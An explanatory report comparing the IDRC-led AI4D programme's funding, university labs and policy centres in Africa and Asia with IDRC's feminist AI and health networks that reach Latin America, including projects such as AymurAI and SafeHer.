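# AI4D Africa compared with IDRC's AI for development work in Asia and Latin America

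## How one African programme became a programme for Africa and Asia, with Latin America attached

Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) funds AI research, training and policy work in poorer countries. It is a programme of the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian Crown corporation that funds research in the developing world. IDRC and Sida, Sweden's development agency, started it in 2020 as AI4D Africa. In 2024 the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) became the main funder, and the programme now covers Africa and parts of Asia and the Pacific. Latin America has never had its own AI4D programme, but IDRC supports work there through worldwide networks on feminist AI and on health.

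IDRC wants all this work to promote responsible AI, which its *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines as designing, building and using AI systems so that they are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development*, which announced the UK partnership in November 2023, used "ethical, inclusive and sustainable", and AI4D now uses all five adjectives. None of these versions includes a test for whether a system is responsible, so the term is mostly a statement of priorities. IDRC wants applications that help with health, farming or schooling, as well as research on bias, job losses and government surveillance.

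### Plans for three regions, money for one

In 2018 IDRC published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Development*, with a research agenda for ethical and inclusive AI in the developing world that did not yet favour one region. *Artificial intelligence for development*, an IDRC web page from those early years, describes consultations and workshops that were to lead to research networks in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The aims, which still recur in the programme, were better regulation, applications in the public interest, and skills and infrastructure. The only regional network the page reports as launched is in sub-Saharan Africa.

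AI4D Africa followed in 2020, with CAD 20 million from IDRC and Sida over five years. It funded three policy research hubs (one French-speaking, two English-speaking), three AI laboratories at public universities and nearly 100 locally led innovations.

According to AI4D's timeline, IDRC and Sida put CAD 8 million in 2021 into eight projects on Covid-19 and health systems in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the Feminist AI Research Network (FAIR) began the same year. Two more projects followed in 2022. The Global Index on Responsible AI is a CAD 3 million country ranking that IDRC developed with Canada's foreign ministry, and AI for Global Health (AI4GH) is a CAD 15 million health programme. At the end of 2022, Asia and Latin America were both taking part in these cross-regional projects, but neither had an AI4D budget.

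### The UK comes in, and then Asia

IDRC and FCDO announced their partnership around the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The partnership was worth nearly CAD 70 million, including CAD 11.2 million from IDRC, and initially focused on Africa. The programme formally began on 15 April 2024, according to *AI for Development* (2025), FCDO's first annual review of it. It is due to end on 31 March 2029.

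In June 2024, at the G7 summit in Italy, the UK and Canada added the Indo-Pacific to the programme. According to IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*, the extra money was CAD 34.7 million from the UK and CAD 6.9 million from IDRC. It was for postgraduate AI training at public universities, computing power, open datasets, innovators and AI governance, which is close to what AI4D already did in Africa. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, linked the extension to Canada's Indo-Pacific Strategy, so foreign policy probably influenced the choice of region.

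Work in Asia took longer to begin. In April 2025 FCDO still described it as a plan for that year, and the organisation Digital Asia Hub was scoping what the programme should fund. Canadian rules stop federal research funders from supporting researchers with ties to certain named organisations, and IDRC was trying to find out how many researchers in the region this would exclude. The funders had also learned to reduce paperwork. Each now covers particular budget lines of the Asian work in full, so projects there do not need financial approval from both.

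The second phase has two stated outcomes. The first is to shape policy, so that governments adopt AI rules that limit harm and promote inclusion, sustainability and human rights. The second is to scale innovation, which means bringing AI applications that help with development problems to many more people. Four pillars support them:

- **AI policy and governance.** Grants to research centres that study AI policy and advise governments, and to regional observatories.
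- **AI fundamentals.** University labs, local datasets and, in AI4D's version of the list, computing power.
- **Innovation.** Research networks and small grants for work on health, education, agriculture, climate adaptation and gender equality.
- **Scaling.** Support for tools that have already shown results.

FCDO's review divides the same work into five pillars because FCDO counts data and skills separately. An executive committee with one senior official from each funder oversees the programme, and IDRC designs and manages the grants. Of the 34 projects that joined the portfolio in the first year, 15 carried over from the African first phase.

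FCDO and IDRC also convene the AI4D Funders Collaborative, a group of donors that have met regularly since 2023 to align their spending. Its core members are FCDO, IDRC, Germany's development ministry (BMZ) and the Gates Foundation. A preview copy of the Collaborative's website also lists Japan's aid agency JICA, Community Jameel and Google.org. The US agency USAID took part too, and agreed to help pay for a computing project before the US government restructured the agency. The group's most concrete result in its first year was an £8 million joint investment by AI4D and the Gates Foundation in a hub for African languages. FCDO no longer scores the programme on convening funders, so the annual reviews will not show how well the Collaborative works.

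### Two funded regions and a coordinated one

IDRC's wording reflects each region's standing. When the CAD 70 million partnership got under way, IDRC wrote that it would also "coordinate" the centre's other AI work in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. After the G7 announcement, Asia had its own funding and was no longer on that list, while Latin America and the Middle East remained on it.

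| Region | Start | Funders | Envelope | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, first phase | 2020 | IDRC, Sida | CAD 20 million | Lay the foundations of a responsible AI ecosystem |
| Africa, second phase | April 2024 | FCDO, IDRC, some additional money from Sida | CAD 68 to 70 million, with an initial focus on Africa | Shape AI policy and scale useful applications |
| Asia and the Pacific | Announced June 2024, work planned from 2025 | FCDO, IDRC | CAD 41.6 million | Reduce inequality through training, data and computing, innovation and governance |
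| Latin America | No regional start; worldwide projects from 2021 | IDRC, with Sida for Covid-19 projects and AI4D supplements for health | No regional envelope | No regional aim; IDRC coordinates its work there with AI4D |

The published budgets of the worldwide programmes do not help fill the gap in the last row, because IDRC does not break them down by region.

FCDO also puts Africa and Asia ahead of Latin America when it evaluates the programme. It measures the policy outcome by the number of countries "in Africa and Asia" that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, so it does not count improvements in Latin American countries.

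The second phase did more than coordinate with work in Latin America. In its first year, it added money to six existing health projects, including a Latin American hub on sexual, reproductive and maternal health. FCDO then counted a policy paper and two datasets from that hub among AI4D's results. Some of the money therefore reaches Latin America, but as a top-up to networks that IDRC had already built, and researchers there have no identifiable sum set aside for them.

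The geography of British aid partly explains this. FCDO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows that the department spent £1.45 billion of aid that year through its country and regional programmes in Africa. It spent less than £7 million in the Americas outside its Caribbean programme, most of it in Colombia. A programme that gets most of its money from FCDO was unlikely to open a Latin American branch, whatever IDRC hoped for in 2018. This is an inference from the spending pattern, since neither funder has given it as a reason.

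### Why the published totals differ

At least seven totals are in circulation. Most of the differences come from the date of the figure and from whose money it includes.

- **November 2023, CAD 130 million.** This is the five-year commitment of a wider group of funders, including the Gates Foundation and USAID. It was never AI4D's budget.
- **November 2023, CAD 68 or 70 million.** Both figures describe the original FCDO and IDRC partnership, before Asia. IDRC rounds up to 70, while AI4D's timeline has CAD 68 million, or £38 million.
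- **June 2024, CAD 100 million.** IDRC gave this as the total after the Indo-Pacific extension. The parts add up to about CAD 110 million, and IDRC now writes "more than CAD100 million".
- **April 2025, £63.6 million and £53 million.** The larger figure is the whole second phase and the smaller one is FCDO's share, which leaves £10.6 million for IDRC.
- **February 2026, £58 million.** This is the UK contribution according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026).

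The Canadian and British figures for the whole phase agree closely. IDRC's two contributions total CAD 18.1 million. If that equals £10.6 million, then £63.6 million is about CAD 109 million. None of these totals includes the CAD 20 million for AI4D Africa.

The £58 million is harder to explain. It equals the £38 million of 2023 plus the £20 million that the UK announced for the Indo-Pacific. But AI4D's timeline gives £38 million as the value of the whole partnership, including IDRC's share. If that is right, the UK contributed nearer £32 million of it and about £52 million overall, and the press release's figure includes some Canadian money. Another possibility is that the UK counts spending outside the programme's approved budget. The £53 million in FCDO's review is the safer figure because it is the budget against which the department reports spending.

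### What the UK aid cuts mean for AI4D

FCDO provides five-sixths of the second phase's money, which exposes AI4D to British budget decisions. In 2025 the UK government decided to cut aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. On 19 March 2026 the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper (2026), set out in *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* how FCDO would divide the smaller budget over the three years to 2028–29.

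AI4D has no line of its own in those allocations, and FCDO has not said publicly which line contains it. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, considered two main candidates, the Global Tech directorate and the research budget, but could not confirm either. Both budgets are due to fall. Global Tech spent £39.1 million of aid in 2025–26 and has £23.7 million, £22.1 million and £23.7 million for the next three years. Research and Analysis falls from £418.0 million to £306.6 million, then to £229.3 million in each of the last two years.

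It matters a good deal whether AI4D's money comes from Global Tech's budget or the research budget. By April 2025 FCDO had paid out only £6.5 million of its £53 million commitment. If it spread the remaining £46.5 million evenly over four years, AI4D would need about £35 million in the three years of the new allocations. That is half of Global Tech's entire budget for those years, so the directorate could hardly protect AI4D without giving up much of its other work. The same sum would be less than 5% of the research budget.

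The figures do not show what will happen to the programme itself. FCDO (2026) wrote in its equality assessment of the allocations that centrally managed programmes would lose about 42% overall and research and development 44%, but that most decisions on individual programmes were still to come. It promised to confirm them through the Development Tracker, its public database of aid projects. In its July 2026 annual report, the department still described the split between programmes after 2026–27 as unfinished. The figures are also hard to compare with those for earlier years because FCDO reorganised its headings, as Bond's *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality of aid cuts* (2026) also points out. *UK aid spending to 2029*, from the UK's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), cautions that the figures are only plans.

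By 2028–29, FCDO's country aid will fall to £5 million each for Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda and to zero for South Africa. AI4D has labs in all four countries, but these large cuts are a poor guide to its funding because the country budgets exclude regional programmes that FCDO's central departments run. The cuts may still harm AI4D indirectly. The head of its lab in Ghana, for example, also receives money from FCDO's office there, and the aid budget for Ghana will fall from £10.4 million to £5 million by 2027–28.

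FCDO's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* (2026) covers a research portfolio of up to £1 billion by 2030. The department expects the main benefits to go to people in Africa and in South and West Asia. If AI4D has to follow those priorities, its African and South Asian work fits them better than its plans for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and work in Latin America fits them least.

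The UK government has still continued to announce new spending. A month before the allocations, it announced support for three AI4D initiatives: an Asian observatory on responsible AI, the hub for African languages, and a computing hub at the University of Cape Town. FCDO has since launched a programme on AI for scientific discovery that prioritises weather prediction, crop engineering and drug discovery. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* presents it as building on AI4D, but it is a separate programme within the research portfolio, and the announcement added nothing to AI4D's £53 million.

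## University labs and policy centres in Africa and Asia

IDRC and its partners want AI4D to create lasting institutions as well as research projects. In Africa, they have mostly done this through AI labs at public universities and through policy centres that advise governments. IDRC has now begun both kinds of work in Asia, where it makes fewer grants and each one covers several institutions.

### How IDRC chose the first African labs

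IDRC and Sida accepted applications for the first labs from 15 February to 19 March 2021. Each lab would get CAD 1 million over three years (AI4D, 2021). They had funding for two labs, one at an English-speaking university and one at a French-speaking one. Applicants had to be state universities in low or lower-middle-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa, with a record of research on AI and on related issues such as human rights or gender equality.

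Universities first sent an expression of interest of up to 4,000 words. IDRC checked the applicants' eligibility, and two IDRC programme officers and one Sida officer ranked the applications. The funders meant to shortlist three universities in each of the two language groups, ask those six for full proposals and pick one winner per group.

The call included an indicative list of what a lab should do:

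- Write a research agenda based on national or local priorities, and carry out projects under it with people from several disciplines.
- Develop AI courses and make the teaching materials openly available.
- Bring in master's and PhD students as well as established researchers, and plan how to keep going after the grant ends.
- Work with companies on new applications and, where appropriate, help bring them into wider use.
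- Take part in AI4D's conferences, its governance committee and its shared monitoring.

In the end there were three labs, which IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development* introduces. The University of Dodoma and the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology jointly run one in Tanzania. CITADEL, in Burkina Faso, serves French-speaking researchers. The Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) is at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Germany's development agency GIZ shares RAIL's cost, which may be how the funders could afford a third lab. According to AI4D, IDRC's first grant to RAIL was CAD 550,800, so not every lab got the full million from IDRC. Alongside the labs, the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya ran a scholarship scheme for 27 PhD students and four early-career academics.

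RAIL is the best-documented example of how a lab uses AI4D money. In the year to March 2025, according to FCDO, it released recordings of English accents from across Ghana, annotated pictures of diseased crop leaves, and measurements from a pilot site that grows crops under solar panels. Seventeen of its researchers were working on devices for people with disabilities, including an AI-enabled wheelchair. It also won €1.03 million from the French embassy, more than twice IDRC's first grant. This shows that RAIL can attract other donors, but AI4D still supports the lab, so it has not yet shown that it could manage without that support.

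### Why the lab counts disagree

AI4D added most of its labs in the second phase. In April 2025 FCDO counted 12 labs in 11 countries: two in Senegal and one each in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mali, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. IDRC alone pays for the labs in Burkina Faso and Mali, and FCDO supports the other ten. FCDO described the Nigerian and Ethiopian labs as "soon to be established", so at most ten labs were open at the time.

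The University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* and the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* both describe the hub as the twelfth lab in the network. The UK document also describes it as the second in South Africa, so it cannot be the South African lab that FCDO counted in April. Adding it to FCDO's list gives 13 labs rather than 12.

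The funders probably left out one lab, in Nigeria or Ethiopia, that had still not opened, although neither funder has explained the number. AI4D's *Expert Directory* now includes project leaders at what appear to be all 13 labs, among them the Nigeria AI Research Lab and the University of Cape Town. The directory does not mark which institutions are labs, so identifying them requires matching names to countries. The best count is still 13 labs in 11 countries.

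Two other figures are less useful. AI4D's website still showed ten labs at the start of 2026, which fits either the labs open in April 2025 or those FCDO supports. In *AI4D Labs Network Discusses Partnership for Inter-Lab Collaboration on AI*, the University of Rwanda's centre for the internet of things (ACEIoT) counted 13 labs in 11 other countries before its own had opened. FCDO's list has only 11 labs outside Rwanda, so the count of 13 is probably a mistake.

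The newer labs have much the same role as the first three. Makerere University's lab in Uganda, for example, works on health, agriculture, climate and language processing, and IDRC also expects it to help strengthen the network of African labs. The total grant per lab has changed little, but the amount per year has fallen. In IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Labs*, the grant for the University of Rwanda is CAD 1 million over 48 months, or CAD 250,000 a year. The 2021 call offered the same sum over three years, or about CAD 333,000 a year.

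Cape Town's safety hub is the first lab in the network to specialise in policy and governance. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) divides the hub's work into AI safety, meaning technical ways to make systems reliable, and AI security, meaning defence against deliberate attacks. The hub plans to build tools that detect AI risks in several African languages and to train students and policymakers. It is separate from the AI4D computing hub at the same university. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, leads the safety hub with the university and also runs AI4D's African Observatory on Responsible AI.

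### The policy centres and the African Observatory

IDRC and Sida divided their policy money by language as well. They offered two centres up to CAD 1.5 million each over three years, according to Research Professional News. One was to be in a French-speaking country and the other in an English-speaking country in East or Southern Africa. The funders wanted independent organisations with a record of AI research and of turning research into policy. Again they ended up with three, as IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* describes:

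- Research ICT Africa, a think tank in South Africa, covers Southern Africa.
- The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), at Strathmore University in Kenya, covers East Africa.
- Niyel, an advocacy firm in Senegal, runs a network of French-speaking researchers and covers West and Central Africa.

AI4D lists Research ICT Africa's grant at CAD 1,247,800, which is below the maximum but more than twice what IDRC first gave RAIL. The centres use their money in rather different ways. CIPIT mapped AI projects and companies across the continent and found that women made up 29% of the AI workforce. Niyel puts more of its effort into working directly with governments, and FCDO credits it with steering cooperation between several French-speaking governments.

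The labs' main purpose is training and research, but governments also go to them for advice. RAIL's head contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy, for instance, and Senegalese ministers attended the January 2025 launch of the two labs in Senegal.

IDRC paid for two Africa-wide projects as well as the regional centres. In one, the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, worked on a model AI policy that governments could adapt. The other, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, was set up to study the effects of AI in Africa and give Africans a stronger voice in global debates. It started at Research ICT Africa under Rachel Adams, who now heads the Global Center on AI Governance.

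The Observatory recently added questions about AI to a national survey of South Africans, with 3,095 interviews, and found that about two-thirds of people had a very limited understanding of the term. It also published a searchable map of African AI applications and ran a free online course that drew more than 1,000 registrations, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

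The Center also runs the secretariat for a network of AI policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia. The network is one of the few direct links between the two regions, but it connects officials, and AI4D's labs and policy centres are not members.

### What IDRC is building in Asia

Digital Asia Hub's scoping study came before IDRC's main Asian grants. According to FCDO, the study combined desk research, on-site studies and consultations, and was meant to find AI research that could grow and to guide how the programme would operate. A large consultation workshop also took place in February 2025 alongside RightsCon, a digital rights conference. Digital Asia Hub was still analysing the results that April.

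The study could do little to change the programme's aims, because IDRC had announced them in June 2024, but it could still affect the choice of partners and the form of the grants. It is hard to tell whether the study or the workshop affected these choices, because FCDO's review contains no findings from either.

Two grants of almost the same size followed. IDRC probably planned them together, because their project numbers are consecutive. IDRC's *AI4D labs coordination hub for Asia* sets aside CAD 2,932,300 over 36 months for three multidisciplinary labs and a hub. The hub will coordinate the labs' research priorities, pass on their money as sub-grants and share their evidence with policymakers. Unlike in Africa, IDRC does not specify that the labs must be at public universities, but postgraduate training at public universities was one of the aims of the Asian extension.

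It is unclear who leads the hub. AI4D lists the Foundation for Information Technology Education and Development, a Philippine organisation, among its project leaders, but does not specify who leads which project. The listing is weak evidence that the foundation leads the hub, because a separate AI4D grant for teacher training would suit it at least as well. IDRC names no labs in its description of the hub but says they will be chosen through a competition, which suggests that it had not chosen any when it wrote the description.

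The policy grant is further along. In IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory*, the budget is CAD 2,998,300, also over 36 months. Four organisations have led it since its launch in February 2026: LIRNEasia, a policy research organisation based in Sri Lanka, the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. LIRNEasia (2026) has published a plan by year:

- **Year 1.** Map six things that AI development depends on (data, computing power, algorithms, skills and labour, the investment climate, and regulation), and compare existing AI indices to see where countries stand. Set up a community of practice and develop a framework for evaluating responsible AI innovations.
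- **Years 2 and 3.** Work with governments on policy, train people, run events for developers of AI tools and hold at least one large regional meeting.

The mapping, the country comparisons and a collection of use cases will continue throughout. By July 2026 LIRNEasia had begun the preliminary mapping and comparison work, so it is far too early to tell whether the Observatory has influenced any policy.

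The Asian Observatory has a broader job than the African one. In Africa, three regional centres do most of the direct work with governments, and a separate observatory does continental research. In Asia, one consortium is supposed to do both across South and Southeast Asia. If its four leaders split the budget evenly, each would get about CAD 750,000, less than the CAD 1.25 million Research ICT Africa received for Southern Africa alone.

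### How far the Asian money goes

IDRC has a handful of other AI4D grants that reach Asia, but most are small or cover other regions too.

| Grant | CAD | Months | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia AI4D Observatory | 2,998,300 | 36 | South and Southeast Asia |
| Labs coordination hub | 2,932,300 | 36 | South Asia, Far East Asia |
| Feminist and inclusive AI network | 500,000 | 24 | South and Southeast Asia |
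| Evaluation of AI uses | 1,365,300 | 40 | South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa |
| AI and digital governance | 134,000 | 12 | India, Middle East, South America, sub-Saharan Africa |

The three purely Asian grants add up to CAD 6.4 million, about 15% of the CAD 41.6 million extension. Counting the two shared grants in full raises the total to CAD 7.9 million, or 19%. This list may well be incomplete. It leaves out the teacher-training grant, which IDRC describes as covering the Global South as a whole, and extra money for an existing health hub in South Asia. Some of the extension will also cover the programme's running costs. In the first year of the second phase, 14% of FCDO's budget went on delivery and indirect costs, and a similar share of the extension would leave about CAD 36 million for research.

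Even so, the identifiable grants fall well short of the announcement. One of the extension's four aims was better computing power and open datasets, and another was direct support for innovators. None of the grants in the table is mainly for either, although the labs may do some of this work. The 2024 announcement also covered the Pacific, but the two largest grants do not list it among their regions.

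The second phase ends on 31 March 2029, only weeks after the Asian Observatory's three years are up. A new 36-month grant would already run past that date, so the funders will have to make shorter grants or extend the programme if they want to spend much more of the Asian money on building institutions.

If the hub kept none of its grant, the three Asian labs would receive an average of CAD 977,433 each. IDRC promises the labs "most of the funding", which could mean anything above half. If the hub kept a fifth, the average would be about CAD 782,000. If it kept nearly half, the average would be close to CAD 489,000, less than RAIL's first grant from IDRC.

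The Asian labs will therefore get less in total than the CAD 1 million that Rwanda's lab received, but not necessarily less per year. Over a full 36 months, they would match Rwanda's CAD 250,000 a year if the hub kept no more than about 23% of the funding. Their main disadvantage is probably time. The hub's 36 months seem to include the competition to select the labs, so none of them is likely to get three full years, which is a short time for seeing PhD students through to completion.

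### Coordination came later in Africa

In Africa, IDRC and Sida funded individual labs and asked them to cooperate. The 2021 call required some participation in a network, but no lab had a grant to run it. By April 2025, AI4D had given RAIL a coordination grant to help the labs in all 11 countries work more closely together. It had also funded the African Observatory to work with Niyel on coordinating the three policy centres. FCDO presents both grants as changes AI4D made to connect its partners better.

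As part of the labs' coordination, RAIL's head, Jerry John Kponyo, facilitated a day of discussion among 23 delegates from the network at a workshop in Rwanda. They compared their research results and the problems they had met while the university was setting up its own lab. Later, in October 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance helped bring more than 150 people from across AI4D to Cape Town.

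In Asia, IDRC has put the coordinating hub and the labs into the same grant, and the hub will administer the labs' sub-grants. In Africa, IDRC and Sida officers ranked the applicants themselves. The Asian arrangement should make it easier for the hub to get the labs to cooperate, but a weak or slow hub would delay all three labs, a risk that African labs with their own IDRC grants do not face.

The Asian design may reflect a lesson from Africa, but this is an inference, as IDRC does not give that reason in its description of the hub. When it announced the Asian extension, IDRC promised in general terms to learn from AI4D's existing work, and its examples were an app for women's safety on public transport and an air-pollution monitor. In its review, FCDO identifies only one African lesson that the Asian work adopted, the simpler division of budget lines between the two funders.

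IDRC may have had other reasons for starting with a hub. Its health networks already used regional hubs that make sub-grants, so it had a working model from outside the African labs. One grant is also easier for IDRC to manage than four. By 2025, IDRC was worried that a surge of donor money could overwhelm the small number of suitable African institutions, and was considering stronger intermediaries to receive some of it. The Asian hub looks like such an intermediary, although IDRC was discussing that idea for Africa.

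## Feminist AI and health networks that reach Latin America

Most of IDRC's known AI funding for Latin America has gone through two worldwide AI networks, which IDRC was already running through regional hubs before it planned a network for the Asian labs. The Feminist AI Research Network (FAIR) paid small teams to write papers on AI and inequality and then to build tools from the best ideas. AI for Global Health (AI4GH) funds AI for clinics and public health services. IDRC set up both networks separately from AI4D Africa, but AI4D money has since gone into AI4GH and FAIR's successor.

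### From paper to prototype to pilot

FAIR received CAD 2 million for 36 months, according to IDRC's *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion*. The A+ Alliance, a coalition of technologists, academics and activists, ran it. Women at the Table, a civil society organisation in Geneva, led the alliance with the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, which managed the money.

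A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI* defines feminist AI as AI "harnessed to deliver equality outcomes" and designed with inclusion at its core. This definition covers more than removing bias from existing systems. It would include, for example, a tool that helps women report harassment or one that shows how courts handle domestic violence.

The network had three regional hubs: Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico for Latin America, Chulalongkorn University in Thailand for Southeast Asia, and the American University in Cairo for the Middle East and North Africa. The hubs mentored teams and put them in touch with each other, but did not pay them. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues explain in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI* that the Costa Rica institute signed a contract with each team. It paid half the money at the start and the rest once it had checked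 the finished work.

Each stage lasted six months. The first call for proposals, A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI* (2021), offered these amounts:

- CAD 8,000 for a paper by two lead researchers from different disciplines, both living in the Global South. It had to include a plan for applied research and suggest communities to work with.
- CAD 75,000 for a prototype, on top of whatever a partner organisation contributed.
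- CAD 50,000 to start a pilot with a partner.

Teams in sub-Saharan Africa could not lead a proposal, because the call covered only FAIR's three regions. AI4D Africa still had a seat on the committee that assessed the proposals, so the two programmes had at least one formal link from the beginning.

The alliance planned to fund nine papers a year for three years. Three of each year's papers would become prototypes, and one of those would become a pilot. At the 2021 rates, the papers, prototypes and pilots would have cost CAD 1.04 million, about half the grant. The other half was for the alliance and the hubs.

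FAIR ended up with 18 projects instead of 27, but five reached the pilot stage, two more than planned. The table places each project at the furthest stage it reached.

| Region | Paper | Prototype | Pilot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Egypt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Worldwide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

Six of the ten Latin American projects went further than publishing a paper, compared with one of the five Asian projects. The numbers are too small to show that the Latin American proposals were better. A pilot also needed a willing partner, and some of the Latin American teams had found one early.

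### AymurAI in the courts

AymurAI was FAIR's first pilot and is the best example of a project that went through all three stages. It came from DataGénero, an Argentine organisation that collects data on gender. Its founder, Ivana Feldfeber, wanted to know what happens before a woman is murdered, but the information was scattered across court rulings that nobody had turned into usable data.

The team's paper proposed automated tools for courts in Argentina and Mexico. DataGénero worked on the prototype with the judge and staff of Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires, which has had an open data policy since 2016. During the 2024 pilot, the A+ Alliance wanted to add more courts and find partners in other Spanish-speaking countries. The team planned interviews and observation in Courts 10 and 14 to see whether the tool changed how staff handled open data.

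The first of AymurAI's two functions removes personal details from a ruling so that the court can publish it. A staff member loads the document, and the software marks names, addresses and other sensitive details and suggests a replacement label for each. The staff member then corrects mistakes and adds anything the software missed. A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI* treats missed details as the more serious error because they could expose a victim once the ruling is public.

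The second function extracts data such as the type of violence, how often it happened, whether children were present and the economic circumstances of the people involved. The employee checks the data on a form, and the software then adds the case to a database. The software runs on the courts' own servers and does not use a large language model, so court files do not pass through a technology company's cloud service.

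Courts have kept using AymurAI since FAIR ended. KTH's *When data makes a difference* (May 2025) reported that several Argentine criminal courts and the prosecutor's office in Costa Rica were using it. In September 2025, Pablo Casas presented it to the AI committee of the Buenos Aires city judiciary. According to the minutes (Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025*), the tool was also in use at the city's public guardianship office, in courts in the provinces of Chubut, Entre Ríos and Misiones, and in Chile.

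The council's *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026) dates the committee's official approval to the same meeting, although the minutes record a presentation but no vote. By August 2026, court staff could open AymurAI from their work desktops and connect to the council's server. Mexico was half of the original plan but does not appear among the places where the tool is in use.

By November 2025, AymurAI had data from more than 10,000 rulings, according to *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025), a SciDev.Net article that IDRC sponsored. Most of the evidence of AymurAI's success comes from people who built, promoted or funded it, but the council's manual is good evidence that a public institution has adopted it. It is much harder to tell whether the data has helped prevent violence. Feldfeber claims only that the tool makes violence visible so that governments and civil society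 can act.

A project that received the standard 2021 amount at each of FAIR's three stages would have received CAD 133,000 in total. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation later gave DataGénero more than that in a single grant, $150,000 to expand AymurAI and train its models for courts in Latin America.

### E.D.I.A. and SafeHer

E.D.I.A., also from Argentina, lets people look for stereotypes in language software without writing code. Such software often represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. If the list for "nurse" is closer to the one for "woman" than to the one for "man", the software has probably absorbed a stereotype. Experts on discrimination know which associations to look for, but most existing tests require technical skills they lack.

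Two computer scientists in Córdoba built the tool with Vía Libre, an Argentine NGO. At first it could test only single words, but within six months it could also test words in context and combine two kinds of bias, such as gender and body size. In the pilot, the team set out to train 500 secondary school teachers to use it in class and to build a dataset of Argentine stereotypes. E.D.I.A. won an award from Mozilla's Data Futures Lab in 2024. The third Latin American pilot, SOF+IA, is a Chilean chatbot that advises people who face harassment on social media.

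SafeHer, the only Asian pilot, is a safety app for women on public transport in Manila, where at least 80% of women report harassment or sexual assault. Hazel Biana, a philosophy professor at De La Salle University, found that most existing apps told women to protect themselves, for instance by staying alert or carrying a weapon. Her team asked women what they wanted instead. According to IDRC's *Feminist AI Research Network*, the app can send an emergency alert, share the user's location, detect screams and help women travelling alone find each other.

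SafeHer was less advanced than AymurAI. The team ran successful simulations with the Manila police, and the university planned to offer the app to its female students, but IDRC still described it as in early testing. IDRC illustrates AI4D's expansion beyond Africa with a photograph of the prototype, although FAIR funded the prototype.

### Africa's separate gender network

While FAIR worked in the other three regions, AI4D Africa paid for its own network on AI and gender. Initiative Prospective Agricole et Rurale, a research organisation in Senegal, led this network for 36 months. The two networks' project numbers are 13 apart, so IDRC probably prepared them at about the same time.

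IDRC's *Artificial intelligence for gender equality and inclusion innovation research network* lists the African network's budget as CAD 973,564, while AI4D's *AI for Gender Equality and Inclusion Innovation Research Network* lists it as CAD 1,225,700. Neither organisation explains the gap of about CAD 252,000. IDRC marks the project as completed and gives an amount exact to the dollar, whereas most of its grants are in round hundreds. IDRC may therefore have originally approved the higher amount and spent the lower one.

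IDRC wanted six to ten projects to develop, test and try to scale African AI tools. AI4D lists nine, with two each in Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria and one each in Uganda, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Four are about farming, fishing or food, and three about language technology. A team at Makerere University, for example, studied how gender bias gets into speech recognition for African languages.

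Most of the nine are literature reviews or scoping studies, so they resemble FAIR's papers more than its prototypes. One clear exception is a project in Ethiopia to build a translation system that detects and reduces gender bias. AI4D's descriptions are of plans, though, so some teams may have built more than they proposed.

The African researchers then got a grant specifically for scaling. IDRC's *Gender and Responsible AI Network (GRAIN) scaling hub* lists it as CAD 1,004,500 over 24 months, under the partnership with FCDO. The hub will support promising tools, study how to bring them into wider use, and write guidelines for developers on gender and inclusion. By contrast, IDRC's main follow-up to FAIR was a new research network, and AymurAI and E.D.I.A. turned to American foundations for money to expand.

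### One network for four regions

From 2025 IDRC brought the feminist AI and health strands together in the Inclusive AI Research Network. IDRC's *CIAIRN* grant provides the network with CAD 2,347,400 over 24 months for work in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East and for a global coordinating body. IDRC lists the grant under AI4D, so the programme now supports feminist AI research in Latin America as well as health research.

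The Feminist Internet Research Network hosts the global hub. Its *About the Inclusive AI Research Network (IAIRN)* lists 13 participating countries. Ten are the countries where FAIR had projects, and the other three, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda, are those IDRC lists for the African gender network. IAIRN therefore looks very much like a merger of the two older networks.

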